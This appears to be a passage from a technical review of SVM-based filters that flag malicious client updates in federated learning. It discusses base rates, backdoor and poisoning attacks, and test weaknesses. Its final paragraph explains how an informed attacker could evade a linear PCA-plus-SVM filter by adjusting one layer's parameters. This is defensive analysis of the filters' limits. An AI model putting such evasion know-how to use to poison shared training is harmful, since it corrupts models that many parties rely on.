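A filter's usefulness also depends on the share of attackers. Suppose a filter misclassifies 10% of honest clients and 10% of malicious ones, which roughly corresponds to an F1 of 90% when half of the clients are malicious. In that case, 90% of the clients it flags are malicious. If only 5 of 50 clients are malicious, it would flag 4.5 honest clients and 4.5 malicious ones on average, so half of the flagged clients would be honest. If 27 of 30 clients are malicious, it would accept 2.7 of each on average, so half of the accepted updates would be malicious.

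Most of the attacks were conspicuous. One attacker in the tests by Raza and colleagues set every parameter to the same constant, such as 100. Another, in the FedGuard tests, replaced the parameters with random numbers between −1 and 1. In the backdoor test by Bendoukha and colleagues, 90% of each attacker's images contained the trigger. A reversed update is also easy to detect. In the Gaussian model, reversal changes m to −m, a shift of twice the length of m. If m is as long as the noise, the shift is 2,000, about thirty times the shift a simple distance test needs.

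The FedGuard tests included simplified versions of two attacks designed to evade defences. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, malicious clients all shift each parameter slightly in the same direction, so their changes add up. Jiang and colleagues instead added random noise to each malicious client's parameters, which largely cancels in the average if the noise is independent. Their version of an attack on Krum halved every parameter.

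Simulated labels also make the tests easier. Bendoukha and colleagues tested each filter on the kind of attack it was trained to recognise, although they varied the size, position and target label of the backdoor trigger in training. FedGuard's shadow models also imitate known attacks. Neither study reports testing an SVM on a type of attack that was left out of its training. One-class detectors don't have this problem, since they learn only from benign examples.

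Nearly all of these detectors depend on clean data that resembles the clients' data. In their tests on photographs and traffic signs, Bendoukha and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the same dataset that they divided among the clients. Their income test was more realistic, because they trained the filter on data from California and the clients had data from ten other states. Raza and colleagues say that their method won't work if very different examples or new classes keep appearing, as in rare disease detection.

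It is also unclear how much of the success is due to SVMs, because Raza, Jiang, Bendoukha and their colleagues don't compare the SVM with another classifier on the same inputs. With only two informative features, for example, a simple threshold might work as well.

Few of the attackers adapted to the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack. Raza and colleagues assumed in their threat model that attackers know the whole detector and can query it, but they tested only attacks that did not adapt to it.

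An informed attacker could evade the filters by Bendoukha and colleagues. Supervised PCA is a linear projection, so a linear SVM applied after it amounts to a single weighted sum of the layer's parameters. An attacker who can estimate the weights, perhaps by training a similar filter on public data, can adjust the layer until that sum looks honest. In the Gaussian example with 1,728 coordinates and a shift of 3, this takes an adjustment of about 2.6, while honest noise has a length of about 42. The adjustment weakens the attack in that layer, leaving a shift of about 1.5, but doesn't affect the rest of the network, which the filter doesn't check.
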